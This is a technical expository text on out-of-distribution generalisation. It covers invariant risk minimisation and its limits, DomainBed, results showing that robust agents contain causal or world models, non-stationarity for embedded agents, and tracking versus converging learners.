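The direction of causation between input and label also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues cite Bernhard Schölkopf, who wrote about the question with colleagues in 2012, for the view that *P(y|x)* is often stable when the input causes the label and often changes when the label causes the input. Flu causes fever, and in the earlier example an epidemic raised the chance that a feverish patient had flu from 50% to 90%. Schölkopf also counts handwritten digits as effects of their labels, because the writer's intention caused the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues reply, in a dialogue between two invented students, that most labels in supervised learning come from people who looked at the picture,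 so the picture causes the label and ERM has a good chance of success. This argument doesn't apply to an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result, because the label does not come from the image.

In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that fits a regression on each subset of the measured variables and checks whether the errors have the same distribution in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original method handles only linear models and that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method would also reject the correct $X_1$ rule in the example above, because that rule's errors have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. It also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which rules out pixels.

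### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an attempt to learn the invariant features directly from raw inputs. The learner keeps the training domains separate, where ordinary practice would shuffle them together. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. It then looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training domain:

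$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint discourages a model from relying on the background. If grass predicts cows 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, the right confidence in "cow" given grass differs between them, so no single classifier built on a "grass" feature is optimal in both.

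The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation that they call IRMv1. They let Φ produce the prediction itself, fix the classifier at "multiply by 1", and penalise the representation if a slightly different multiplier would do better in some domain:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big]$$

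The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

The thermometer example shows how the penalty works. For the ERM rule, the derivative is +0.59 in the domain with σ² = 10 and −0.59 in the other. Shrinking the predictions would help in the first domain and stretching them would help in the second, so the rule pays a penalty in both. For a general rule $aX_1+bX_2$, the penalty in a domain is zero when

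$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0$$

This has to hold for two different values of σ², so the bracket and $b^2$ must both be zero. Then *b* = 0, and *a* is either 0 or 1. The rule with *a* = 0 always predicts zero and has twice the risk of the causal rule, which has *a* = 1. Two domains are therefore enough to identify the causal rule, but λ has to be large. For any λ below about 41, even the ERM rule has a better total score than the causal rule.

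Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on ColoredMNIST, a dataset they built for the purpose. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains. In the test domain, colour usually predicts the wrong label.

| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
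| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by 17 points and raised test accuracy by 50. Its test accuracy came within about six points of the accuracy of a network given no colour information, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem.

### When spurious features look stable

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked when the method is reliable. In their model, the label *y* is +1 or −1. The invariant features have mean $y\mu_c$ in every domain, while the $d_e$ spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ differs between domains. The learner sees a scrambled version of both groups of features and has unlimited data from *E* training domains.

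If the scrambling is linear, the ideal IRM objective selects the best invariant predictor exactly when $E > d_e$. With fewer domains, some combination of spurious features looks invariant. Suppose there are two domains and two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1. The features' averages for *y* = 1 are (1, 2) in one domain and (2, 1) in the other. Their sum averages 3 in both, so the same classifier on top of the sum is optimal in both. IRM includes the sum alongside the invariant features because doing so lowers the training risk. In a new domain where the averages are (−1, −2), the sum predicts the wrong label.

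Two domains were just enough in the thermometer example, which had one spurious feature. Photos could have thousands of spurious features, and few datasets have thousands of domains. Arjovsky and colleagues gave their own linear guarantee, which also requires many domains, about $d-r+d/r$ when the input has *d* numbers and the representation has rank *r*. An input of 1,000 numbers and a representation of rank 10 would require about 1,090. They called this pessimistic because two domains had often been enough in experiments.

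For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the practical IRM objective and still fails. It ignores the spurious features on inputs that resemble the training domains, and uses them just as ERM would on all other inputs. The share of training inputs on which it differs from the ideal predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features, $d_e$. With 1,000 spurious features, this share can be below one in ten trillion, so no realistic sample would reveal the difference. In a domain far enough from the training domains, the predictor behaves like ERM on almost all inputs. If the spurious correlations there are strong enough and reversed, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

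As in the red-pixel problem, a rule can be perfect on everything the learner has seen and arbitrary elsewhere. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective cannot rule it out, but not that training a network would find it. A preference for simple rules might well exclude something so contrived, but the guarantee would then come partly from that preference and not from invariance alone.

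*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical, linear form of IRM, which approximates the original objective, can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems modelled on ColoredMNIST. It can then generalise worse than plain ERM.

Later work tried to repair the method. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM. On one version of ColoredMNIST, the twin had a test risk of 0.29, compared with 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for a predictor with access to the right features. IRMv1 had a test risk of 0.47 or 0.69, depending on how the constraint was enforced. The higher figure equals ln 2, the logarithmic loss of a perfectly invariant but useless predictor that gives every image a 50% chance of each label. Variants still appear, and *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*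 (2025) describes one line of work that uses auxiliary information to divide the data into domains when the domains are unlabelled.

### DomainBed

The counterexamples don't show how well invariance methods work on ordinary datasets. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on the IRM paper, built a common test for this, DomainBed. The first version compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out, then repeated this for every domain. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

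Choosing settings such as λ turned out to be a large part of the problem. A developer normally picks the values that give the best accuracy on held-back data, but held-back data from the training domains have the same spurious features as the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives average accuracy over all hidden domains.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, ColoredMNIST | IRM, ColoredMNIST |
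|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-back data from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

With any of the three, no method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. IRM clearly won on ColoredMNIST only when its settings were chosen using labelled data from the test domain, which is not allowed under the strict definition of OOD generalisation. That dataset also accounts for IRM's small lead in the last row. On the other six, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

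ERM also beat the best published results of specialised methods on four standard datasets. On Office-Home, for example, it reached 67.5%, while the best published result was 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM did better because they used a larger network, random changes to the training images, and careful tuning. They did not claim that nothing could beat ERM. They asked whether anyone should expect a network trained on photos to recognise cartoons, and described every method as a bet on an untestable assumption about what stays the same.

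*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also criticises their testing protocol, because the networks start from weights pretrained on other images, which may leak information about the test domain, and because they are tested on a single domain. Such a leak would be the same kind of problem as the sketches in CLIP's training data.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still treats DomainBed's result as a correction to the earlier literature, attributing most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It adds that large gaps remain on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets, even for methods that do well on synthetic tasks.

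*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that specialised methods help when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as in ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds, and much less when it is subtle and has many dimensions, as in most of DomainBed. In its version of ColoredMNIST, IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 3 points with 500 training examples (72% against 69%) to 1 point with 2,000 (91% against 90%).

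The largest recent gains over ERM come from methods that receive more information. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports improvements of 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA (photos of faces) and 6.6% on ColoredMNIST. Its method is a form of domain adaptation because it uses a few unlabelled examples from the target. Several older adaptation methods did worse than ERM on the same tests, because matching the overall distribution of inputs can align the backgrounds instead of the animals.

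### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that plotting many models' out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy often gives points close to a rising line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If it holds generally, the best way to do well on new data is to do well on familiar data, which is what ERM is for, so the finding seemed to make invariance methods unnecessary. Many researchers also took it as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice.

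In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that many benchmarks show the pattern because their spurious features do not shift enough to do harm, so the benchmarks cannot test whether a model relies on such features.

In the cow-and-camel example, the background rule is right for 95% of training photos and the shape rule for 85%. If the shape rule stays at 85% in a benchmark's test domain and the background rule falls only to 90%, the background rule is more accurate in both domains. A line through the two rules on a plot of test accuracy against training accuracy then slopes upwards. It slopes downwards only if the background rule's test accuracy falls below 85%. A researcher who used the milder test would conclude that relying on the background does no harm, which is true in that test domain but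 false for cows on a beach.

Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They audited the leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case that such benchmarks would miss. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from medical images, but many of the patients in them already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients.

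Averaging across the test set may also explain part of the pattern. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used OOD test sets and found subsets in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. These subsets sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Chance is a poor explanation for coherent subsets of that size, though it could produce some bad subsets in a search like this.

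Direct tests confirm that strong spurious features can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy on new data. *SpurBreast* (2025) presents breast scans in which an irrelevant property correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but not in the test data. When the property was the scanner's magnetic field strength or the image's vertical alignment, accuracy was close to 100% on validation data and about 50% on test data. When it was ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery, test accuracy stayed above 70%. So the harm depends on both how strongly the feature correlates with the label and how easily a network can learn it.

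More varied training data can help models generalise. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes two image-and-text models fine-tuned on examples with many kinds of spurious correlation. The more kinds the training included, the better the models did on kinds they had not seen, but their accuracy on ordinary examples fell. This suggests that they had partly learned to avoid the obvious answer.

The DomainBed result and the criticism of benchmarks are compatible. Well-tuned ERM is hard to beat on the shifts that most benchmarks contain. Whether it is good enough for a particular deployment depends on whether the spurious features shift more there than in the benchmark, which one cannot tell from a benchmark score. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend building test sets around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

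### What low regret under interventions requires

IRM starts from the assumption that causal structure is useful and looks for a method. One can also ask whether causal knowledge is necessary, or whether some other bias in the learner could do the same work. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that it is necessary, under these premises:

- A network of causes and effects describes the environment. It includes every common cause of its variables, and each variable has finitely many values. The agent may observe only some of them.
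- The agent makes a decision, and a known utility function scores it. The decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. Labelling a photo meets this condition and steering a robot usually does not.
- The best policy is not the same under every possible distribution of the variables.
- The shifts include every "local" intervention, which changes a variable's value by a fixed rule without looking at other variables, and every random mixture of such interventions. They can act on hidden variables as well as observed ones.
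- Under each shift σ, the agent has low regret. Its expected utility is within δ of the best possible policy for that shift: $\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta$.

Under the theorem, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. When δ is small, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. If δ is zero, the model is exact. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are those where the numbers happen to cancel out.

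The proof extracts the model from the points at which the agent's answer changes. Suppose an agent has to say whether a patient has flu, and it knows which interventions have taken place. To find the true rate of flu, *p*, an observer imagines a treatment that cures a random share *q* of patients. The rate after treatment is (1 − *q*)*p*, and a perfect agent switches from "flu" to "no flu" when this falls to one half. If the agent switches at *q* = 0.375, *p* must be 0.8. The observer can then add a drug that removes everyone's fever. If the agent still switches at the same point, fever is not a cause of flu.

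In the clinic's training records, only 1.2% of patients without a fever have flu. On a ward where everyone has taken a fever-reducing drug, nobody has a fever and 10% have flu. If a test is worth doing whenever the chance of flu exceeds 5%, a doctor who relies on the old correlation will wrongly skip the test. Richens and Everitt use a similar example of a doctor who moves to a ward whose patients have already been treated, and who cannot experiment on them to relearn the correlations.

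Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. Even unlimited examples from a single domain generally do not show whether *x* causes *y* or *y* causes *x*. Together, the two results therefore imply that a learner with only those examples cannot be sure of low regret under both covariate and label shifts without a further assumption.

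Low regret is a much stronger requirement than invariance. The shape rule is invariant because its error is 15% wherever the cows appear, but an agent that knew how the background had shifted could do better. In the training domain, it could use the background and be wrong 5% of the time. In the deployment domain, where the background is right in only 10% of photos, it could predict the opposite of what the background suggests and be wrong 10% of the time. The shape rule's regret is therefore 10 percentage points in training and 5 in deployment. A classifier can be robust enough for its users without meeting the theorem's premise, and the theorem does not show that such a classifier has a causal model.

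### World models and new goals

A later theorem covers agents whose actions change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives different goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as "reach the workshop, then repair the machine", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

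The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability *P*, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again uses forced choices. Given a goal of the form "achieve A or achieve B", a competent agent pursues whichever is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probabilities.

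For a transition with *P* = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when *n* is 100 and 0.024 when *n* is 1,000. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, must still have an error below 0.071 when *n* is 1,000. For a rare event with *P* = 0.01, the bound is 0.015 when *n* is 100 and δ is 0.1. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not know whether the event can happen at all. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

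They also tried the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the goal length an agent could handle with low average regret.

Generalising to a new goal in a familiar environment is easier than generalising to a new domain, because it requires strictly less knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities, without knowing whether one variable causes another at the same moment. It does need to know this to generalise across domains.

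In both theorems, "has learned a model" means that someone with unlimited access to the agent's policy could calculate a model from it. The theorems do not show that the agent stores the model in a recognisable form or uses it to plan, or that training will produce an agent with such a policy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, then trains an explicit one. Richens and colleagues also see their result as a reason to build explicit models, but the theorem is equally consistent with an agent that acquires its model implicitly while learning to act.

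The theorems' premises exclude much of what real agents face. The 2024 theorem assumes that decisions do not affect the relevant part of the world, although Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this assumption. The 2025 theorem allows actions to have effects but requires full observation and rules that never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the need for full observation. Richens and colleagues conclude that when an agent cannot feasibly learn the rules in advance, nothing guarantees success at long tasks, and the agent will have to do some of its learning as it goes.

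## What non-stationarity means for an agent inside its environment

The theorem that general agents contain world models assumes an environment whose rules never change. But the same environment can have fixed rules for an agent that observes all of it and changing rules for an agent that observes only part of it.

### Stationary processes and fixed decision processes

A sequence of random observations $O_1, O_2, \dots$ is a stationary process if a window of any length has the same distribution whenever it starts:

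$$P(O_1,\dots,O_k)=P(O_{1+s},\dots,O_{k+s}) \quad\text{for all } k \text{ and } s$$

Independent draws from a single distribution form a stationary process, so the i.i.d. assumption of classical learning theory is a special case of stationarity. Observations in a stationary process can also depend on each other. In a place without seasons, a wet day may make rain more likely the next day, but the pattern is the same in March as in October.

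This definition leaves out actions. Reinforcement learning usually adds them with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for what happens next:

$$P(s_{t+1},\,r_{t+1}\mid s_t,\,a_t)$$

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state *s* and reward *r* depend only on the present state and action. The MDP is fixed if these probabilities are the same at every step *t*. Under standard conditions, a fixed MDP has a best policy that never needs to change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in *Position* that this encourages developers to treat learning as a phase that ends once the agent has found that policy.

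### A button and a hidden switch

Suppose a button sits next to a switch. Pressing the button earns one point when the switch is up and loses one point when it is down. Not pressing earns nothing. At every step, the switch has a 1% chance of flipping by itself.

An agent that sees the switch faces a fixed MDP with two states. It should always press when the switch is up and wait when it is down. An agent that sees only the button finds that pressing gains reward every time for about a hundred steps, then loses reward every time for about another hundred. The mechanism has not changed, but the rule linking this agent's observations and actions to its reward keeps reversing.

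| Agent | Average points per step |
|---|---|
| Sees the switch and presses when it is up | 0.50 |
| Sees only the button and has no memory | 0 |
| Sees only the button, presses until it loses, then tries again ten steps later | 0.43 |

The result in the second row holds for any fixed policy, because pressing earns nothing on average. The third agent does much better by remembering the result of its last press, but it cannot tell whether the switch has flipped since then.

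In general, write *o* for what the agent observes and *h* for what is hidden from it. The reward rule that the agent meets in the period around time *t* is then a mixture:

$$P_t(r\mid o,a)=\sum_h P_t(h\mid o)\,P(r\mid o,h,a)$$

The last factor never changes, but the weights $P_t(h\mid o)$ do, because different hidden conditions are common in different periods. The classifier that received only the background of each photo had the same problem when the photos began to show cows on beaches.

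An environment can be non-stationary in this sense even if its observations form a stationary process. If the switch is equally likely to start up or down, the rewards of an agent that always presses have the same distribution in every window of a given length. The reward for pressing still changes during the stretches in which the agent has to act. Researchers in reinforcement learning often mean this looser condition when they call an environment non-stationary. It only makes sense relative to a stated set of observations.

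### Adding everything to the state

One could object that non-stationarity is only a sign of an incomplete description. If a switch reverses the reward, we can include the switch in the state. If the rules follow a timetable, we can include the clock. Any sequence of changing rules $P_t$ becomes a single fixed rule once the state is the pair (*s*, *t*):

$$P\big((s',\,t+1),\,r \mid (s,t),\,a\big)=P_t(s',\,r\mid s,\,a)$$

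Memory can do a similar job when the agent can't observe the missing part. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that a model that compresses past observations and actions can, in principle, resolve every form of partial observability. For the button, the best summary of the past is the probability that the switch is now up. An agent that tracks this probability faces a fixed MDP whose state is that probability.

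The objection is mathematically correct, but a larger state does not necessarily make learning easier. A state that includes the time never recurs, so every future state lies outside the support of the past ones. This is why observing emeralds today cannot rule out that they are "grue". A learner needs states that recur or at least resemble earlier ones, and such states become rarer as more is added to the state.

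Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use a formalism that takes the larger state to its limit. In a history process, the environment *e* is a function from the entire history of actions and observations, together with the next action, to a distribution over the next observation:

$$e:\mathcal{H}\times\mathcal{A}\to\Delta(\mathcal{O})$$

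Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of finite histories, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\Delta(\mathcal{O})$ the set of distributions over observations. The function $e$ is fixed, but the agent never has the same history twice. After a history $h$, it effectively faces a new environment, $e_h(h',a)=e(h\cdot h',a)$, where the dot joins the two histories. Bowling and Elelimy call these successive environments "worlds". They point out that standard benchmarks let agents reset the world and try again, which real agents usually cannot do.

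With only two actions and two possible observations, there are about $10^{60}$ histories of 100 steps, so an agent has to compress its history into a much smaller set of internal states. Two histories that require different actions may end up in the same state, as all histories do for the button agent without memory. To the agent, the rule for that state then seems to change.

Without a repeatable starting point, it is also harder to say what good performance is. Bowling and Elelimy propose judging an agent in the worlds it actually reached. For an alternative policy π, the agent's average regret over *T* steps is

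$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\pi(h_t)-V_{\text{agent}}(h_t)\big)$$

where *V* is the expected discounted reward over a limited period after history $h_t$. An agent is hindsight rational if this regret approaches zero or less for every alternative in a chosen set.

The standard is only as strict as the set of alternatives the agent is compared with. If these are fixed policies that see only the button, an agent that never presses has no regret, because always pressing would also earn zero on average, even though an agent with a simple memory earns 0.43 points per step. Bowling and Elelimy allow richer sets of alternatives. They also concede that the measure does not rank agents, since two agents reach different worlds.

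### Agents smaller than their world

An agent has to compress what it knows about the world if it cannot store the world's whole state. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why an agent inside the world cannot count on storing all of it. Standard theory pictures the agent as a player outside a video game, connected to it only by a screen and a controller. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it has to be smaller than that world, and a complete record of the world would have to include a record of the agent's own memory.

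An agent with *n* bits of memory has at most $2^n$ internal states. If the world has more possible states than that, at least two world states must share an internal state, so the agent cannot tell those two apart.

This does not show that the agent lacks anything it needs. A million lamps that always switch on and off together have only two possible states, which one bit can record. Even when the world has too many states for the agent to store, most differences between them may not affect its reward. The objection about larger states therefore fails only if the part of the world that affects reward is also too big to store.

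In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it can neither perceive the full state nor represent the best action for every state. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), which summarises an earlier talk by Javed, adds that these limits remain even with infinite data. More experience can't help an agent represent a policy that doesn't fit in its memory.

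Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers will not necessarily close the gap, because the world grows more complex as computers improve. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons. Better sensors record the world in more detail, which makes their data harder to simulate. Other agents in the world also benefit from the same computing power. Assuming nearly random moves may be enough to predict a beginner at the board game Go, but predicting AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, requires modelling its whole complicated policy.

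The first reason is weaker than the second, because an agent can ignore details that don't affect its reward, just as a classifier can ignore a faulty pixel. An opponent's strategy determines whether the agent wins, so the agent has to account for it.

### Tracking and converging

An agent too small to represent the best policy for every situation may do better with a policy for its current situation, which it replaces as the situation changes. Such an agent is tracking, which means its parameters keep following recent data instead of converging on a single solution. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can be better than converging even when the world's rules are fixed.

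Their first example is called the Black and White problem. In one version, twenty squares form a ring, with ten black squares in a row followed by ten white ones. At each step, the learner either moves at random to a neighbouring square or looks at the colour of the one it is on. It has to predict the probability *y* of seeing black, using a single adjustable number *w*. After each look, it compares the prediction with the result *z*, which is 1 for black and 0 for white:

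$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}, \qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(z-y)$$

The step size α sets how much each look changes *w*. If α shrinks towards zero, *w* settles at zero and the learner keeps predicting 50%, the best constant prediction. With α = 4, one black square raises the prediction from 50% to 88%, a second raises it to 92%, and a white square then lowers it to 23%.

Tracking works because the next square is usually the same colour as the last. If the learner looks on half of all steps, the colour it sees matches the one from its previous look 94% of the time. In simulations of this version, the average logarithmic loss was 0.69 for the best constant prediction and 0.24 for tracking with the best step size. If the colours were arranged at random around the ring, recent looks would be much less informative.

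The tracking learner's advantage could also be described as memory. A fixed rule that assigns 94% probability to the last colour seen has a loss of about 0.22 and needs only one extra bit of storage. The number *w* serves the same purpose as that bit. So the example shows that a learner with no other memory benefits from changing its parameters, but not that a learner with memory would.

The second example was Go on a 5×5 board. The agents estimated the chance of winning from patterns of stones. The converging agent learned its pattern weights from 250,000 games against itself before each match. The tracking agent started every match from scratch and played 10,000 simulated games from the current position before each move.

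| Largest pattern | Number of features | Matches won by the tracking agent | Computing time per match, tracking and converging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 75 | 62.5% | 3.5 and 10.1 minutes |
| 2 × 2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 5.7 and 13.8 minutes |
| 3 × 3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 9.1 and 22.2 minutes |

A stone in the centre is usually valuable, but in some positions a corner move wins the game. The tracking agent could learn this for the current position, while the converging agent had to use one set of weights for all positions.

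The advantage of tracking grew as the agents gained features, whereas we might expect it to shrink if tracking mainly makes up for a lack of capacity. The comparison also mixes learning with planning, because the tracking agent, unlike the converging agent, used the rules of Go to simulate the rest of the game.

Silver later combined both kinds of weights in a program for nine-by-nine Go. Against the weakest setting of GnuGo, an open-source Go program, it won 5% of games with weights from earlier self-play, 18% with weights learned during the game, and 32% with both, so general knowledge and adjustment to the current game each added something the other lacked.

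A tracking learner has to choose how fast to change. Sutton and colleagues found that learning the step size from experience had a large long-term effect on the Black and White problem, but only a small one on a similar problem where the learner could converge. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a long-term research programme, describes agents that would learn slowly about parts of the environment that seem stable and faster when those parts start to change.

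Agents can have another reason to track in a stationary environment. Many agents estimate how much reward their present policy will bring and use the estimates to improve the policy. As *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* explains, each improvement changes the quantity that the agent is estimating. These changes stop if the policy settles, whereas the colour of the squares around the ring keeps changing.

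### An agent in the Game of Life

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to derive the need for continual learning from embeddedness alone. Earlier work assumed a limit on the agent's memory or computing power. In this paper, the agent is limited because it is part of the computation that runs its world.

They consider worlds that can simulate any algorithm and in which every small part follows the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. It can simulate any computer program, so some finite patch of cells could in principle be an agent.

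Such an agent could contain very little of its world. A patch of 10 by 10 cells can store only 100 bits, but its state after one step depends on the patch itself and the 44 cells around it. Its state after two steps can depend on 96 surrounding cells, and after a hundred steps on 44,000.

Lewandowski and colleagues describe the agent as an automaton, a simple machine with input cells, output cells and internal cells. One function computes the outputs from the inputs and the internal state, and another updates the internal state. In a learning agent, the internal state would include the parameters of its network.

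If outside cells can influence the internal cells only through the input cells over some number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory in a partially observed MDP, where the agent sees only part of the state. This is because the whole grid follows one fixed rule, so its state is Markov. The automaton observes only its input cells, and its outputs are its actions.

This generalises the button and switch example. The world follows a single fixed rule, but the agent inside it sees only part of what determines its next observation. The automaton also has finitely many internal states, so some patterns of behaviour are too complicated for it to produce.

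The result does not guarantee that the agent's observations will be hard to predict. For example, an automaton in an empty region of the Game of Life could receive the same input forever. The result also does not guarantee that the hidden cells matter to anything the agent is trying to achieve. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore have to give the agent a goal to argue that it should keep learning.

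### Interactivity

The goal they propose is called interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity *K(x)*, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence *x*. Write *past* for the agent's inputs and outputs so far and *future* for those of the next *T* steps. Then

$$I_T = K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

The second term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future given the past. An agent that outputs only zeros scores almost nothing because its future is simple, and so does one that outputs coin tosses, because its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience.

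Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the best achievable interactivity grows with the agent's capacity *C*, between limits of roughly α*C* and *C*, where α is some fraction below 1. The upper limit comes from treating the agent as the source of its behaviour, so the behaviour cannot be more complex than the agent. But the definition of interactivity also counts inputs, which come from the environment. If a long, complicated pattern kept repeating in the inputs, even a tiny agent would seem to score highly. The upper limit is much clearer when an agent's only inputs are its own outputs.

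Since no general method can compute algorithmic complexity, they replace it with prediction error for practical use. A predictor tries to forecast the agent's future inputs and outputs. One copy of it is frozen and the other continues to learn. The practical score is

$$\hat I_T=\sum_k\big(\text{error}^2_{\text{frozen}}(k)-\text{error}^2_{\text{learning}}(k)\big)$$

In a simplified example, the predictor stores one number and predicts that the next action will equal it. The learning copy replaces this number with the latest action. If both copies start at 0 and the actions are 1, 2 and 3, the frozen copy has squared errors of 1, 4 and 9, while the learning copy has a squared error of 1 each time. The score is the difference between the totals, 14 − 3 = 11.

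An agent that stops learning scores badly by this measure. If the predictor stops learning, its frozen and learning copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular enough that the predictor could eventually learn it completely, and the frozen copy would then be as accurate as the learning one. To keep scoring, the agent has to keep changing its behaviour in ways that its predictor cannot yet predict but can learn to.

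The researchers tested this in a setting with no outside world. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent's only observation was its own previous action. At every step, the policy planned ten actions ahead and changed its parameters to raise the expected score. The predictor was linear, so its forecasts were weighted sums of its inputs.

They compared policies made from ReLU networks with policies made from deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only weighted sums, apart from a final rescaling. The ReLU policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear policy sustained its interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which a fixed linear predictor can follow only briefly. Making the linear network wider helped a little, and making it deeper helped a lot.

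Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse to loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things. They also mention unstable gradients as a possible cause, since planning ten steps ahead with a four-layer network means computing gradients through the equivalent of 40 layers, which can be unstable. The linear predictor may also have favoured the linear policy, since a ReLU policy had to produce behaviour that a linear predictor could learn. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the two kinds of network would compare in other continual-learning tasks.

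### Whether interactivity is a worthwhile goal

A device that plays back a stored string of 1,000 random bits in an endless loop learns nothing, yet it scores very well on the exact measure. After the first round, the next 1,000 bits have a complexity of about 1,000 on their own, but a very short program can print them when given the earlier bits. The device's interactivity is therefore about 1,000 bits, close to the most that a device with so little memory can achieve.

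This does not contradict the theorem, because the proof counts an automaton as learning for as long as its internal state keeps changing. The looping device has to keep track of its place in the string, so it counts as still learning. A language model with frozen parameters also changes its internal state as it reads a conversation. The theorem shows that an agent needs a changing memory to score well, but it doesn't show that the agent needs to keep changing its parameters.

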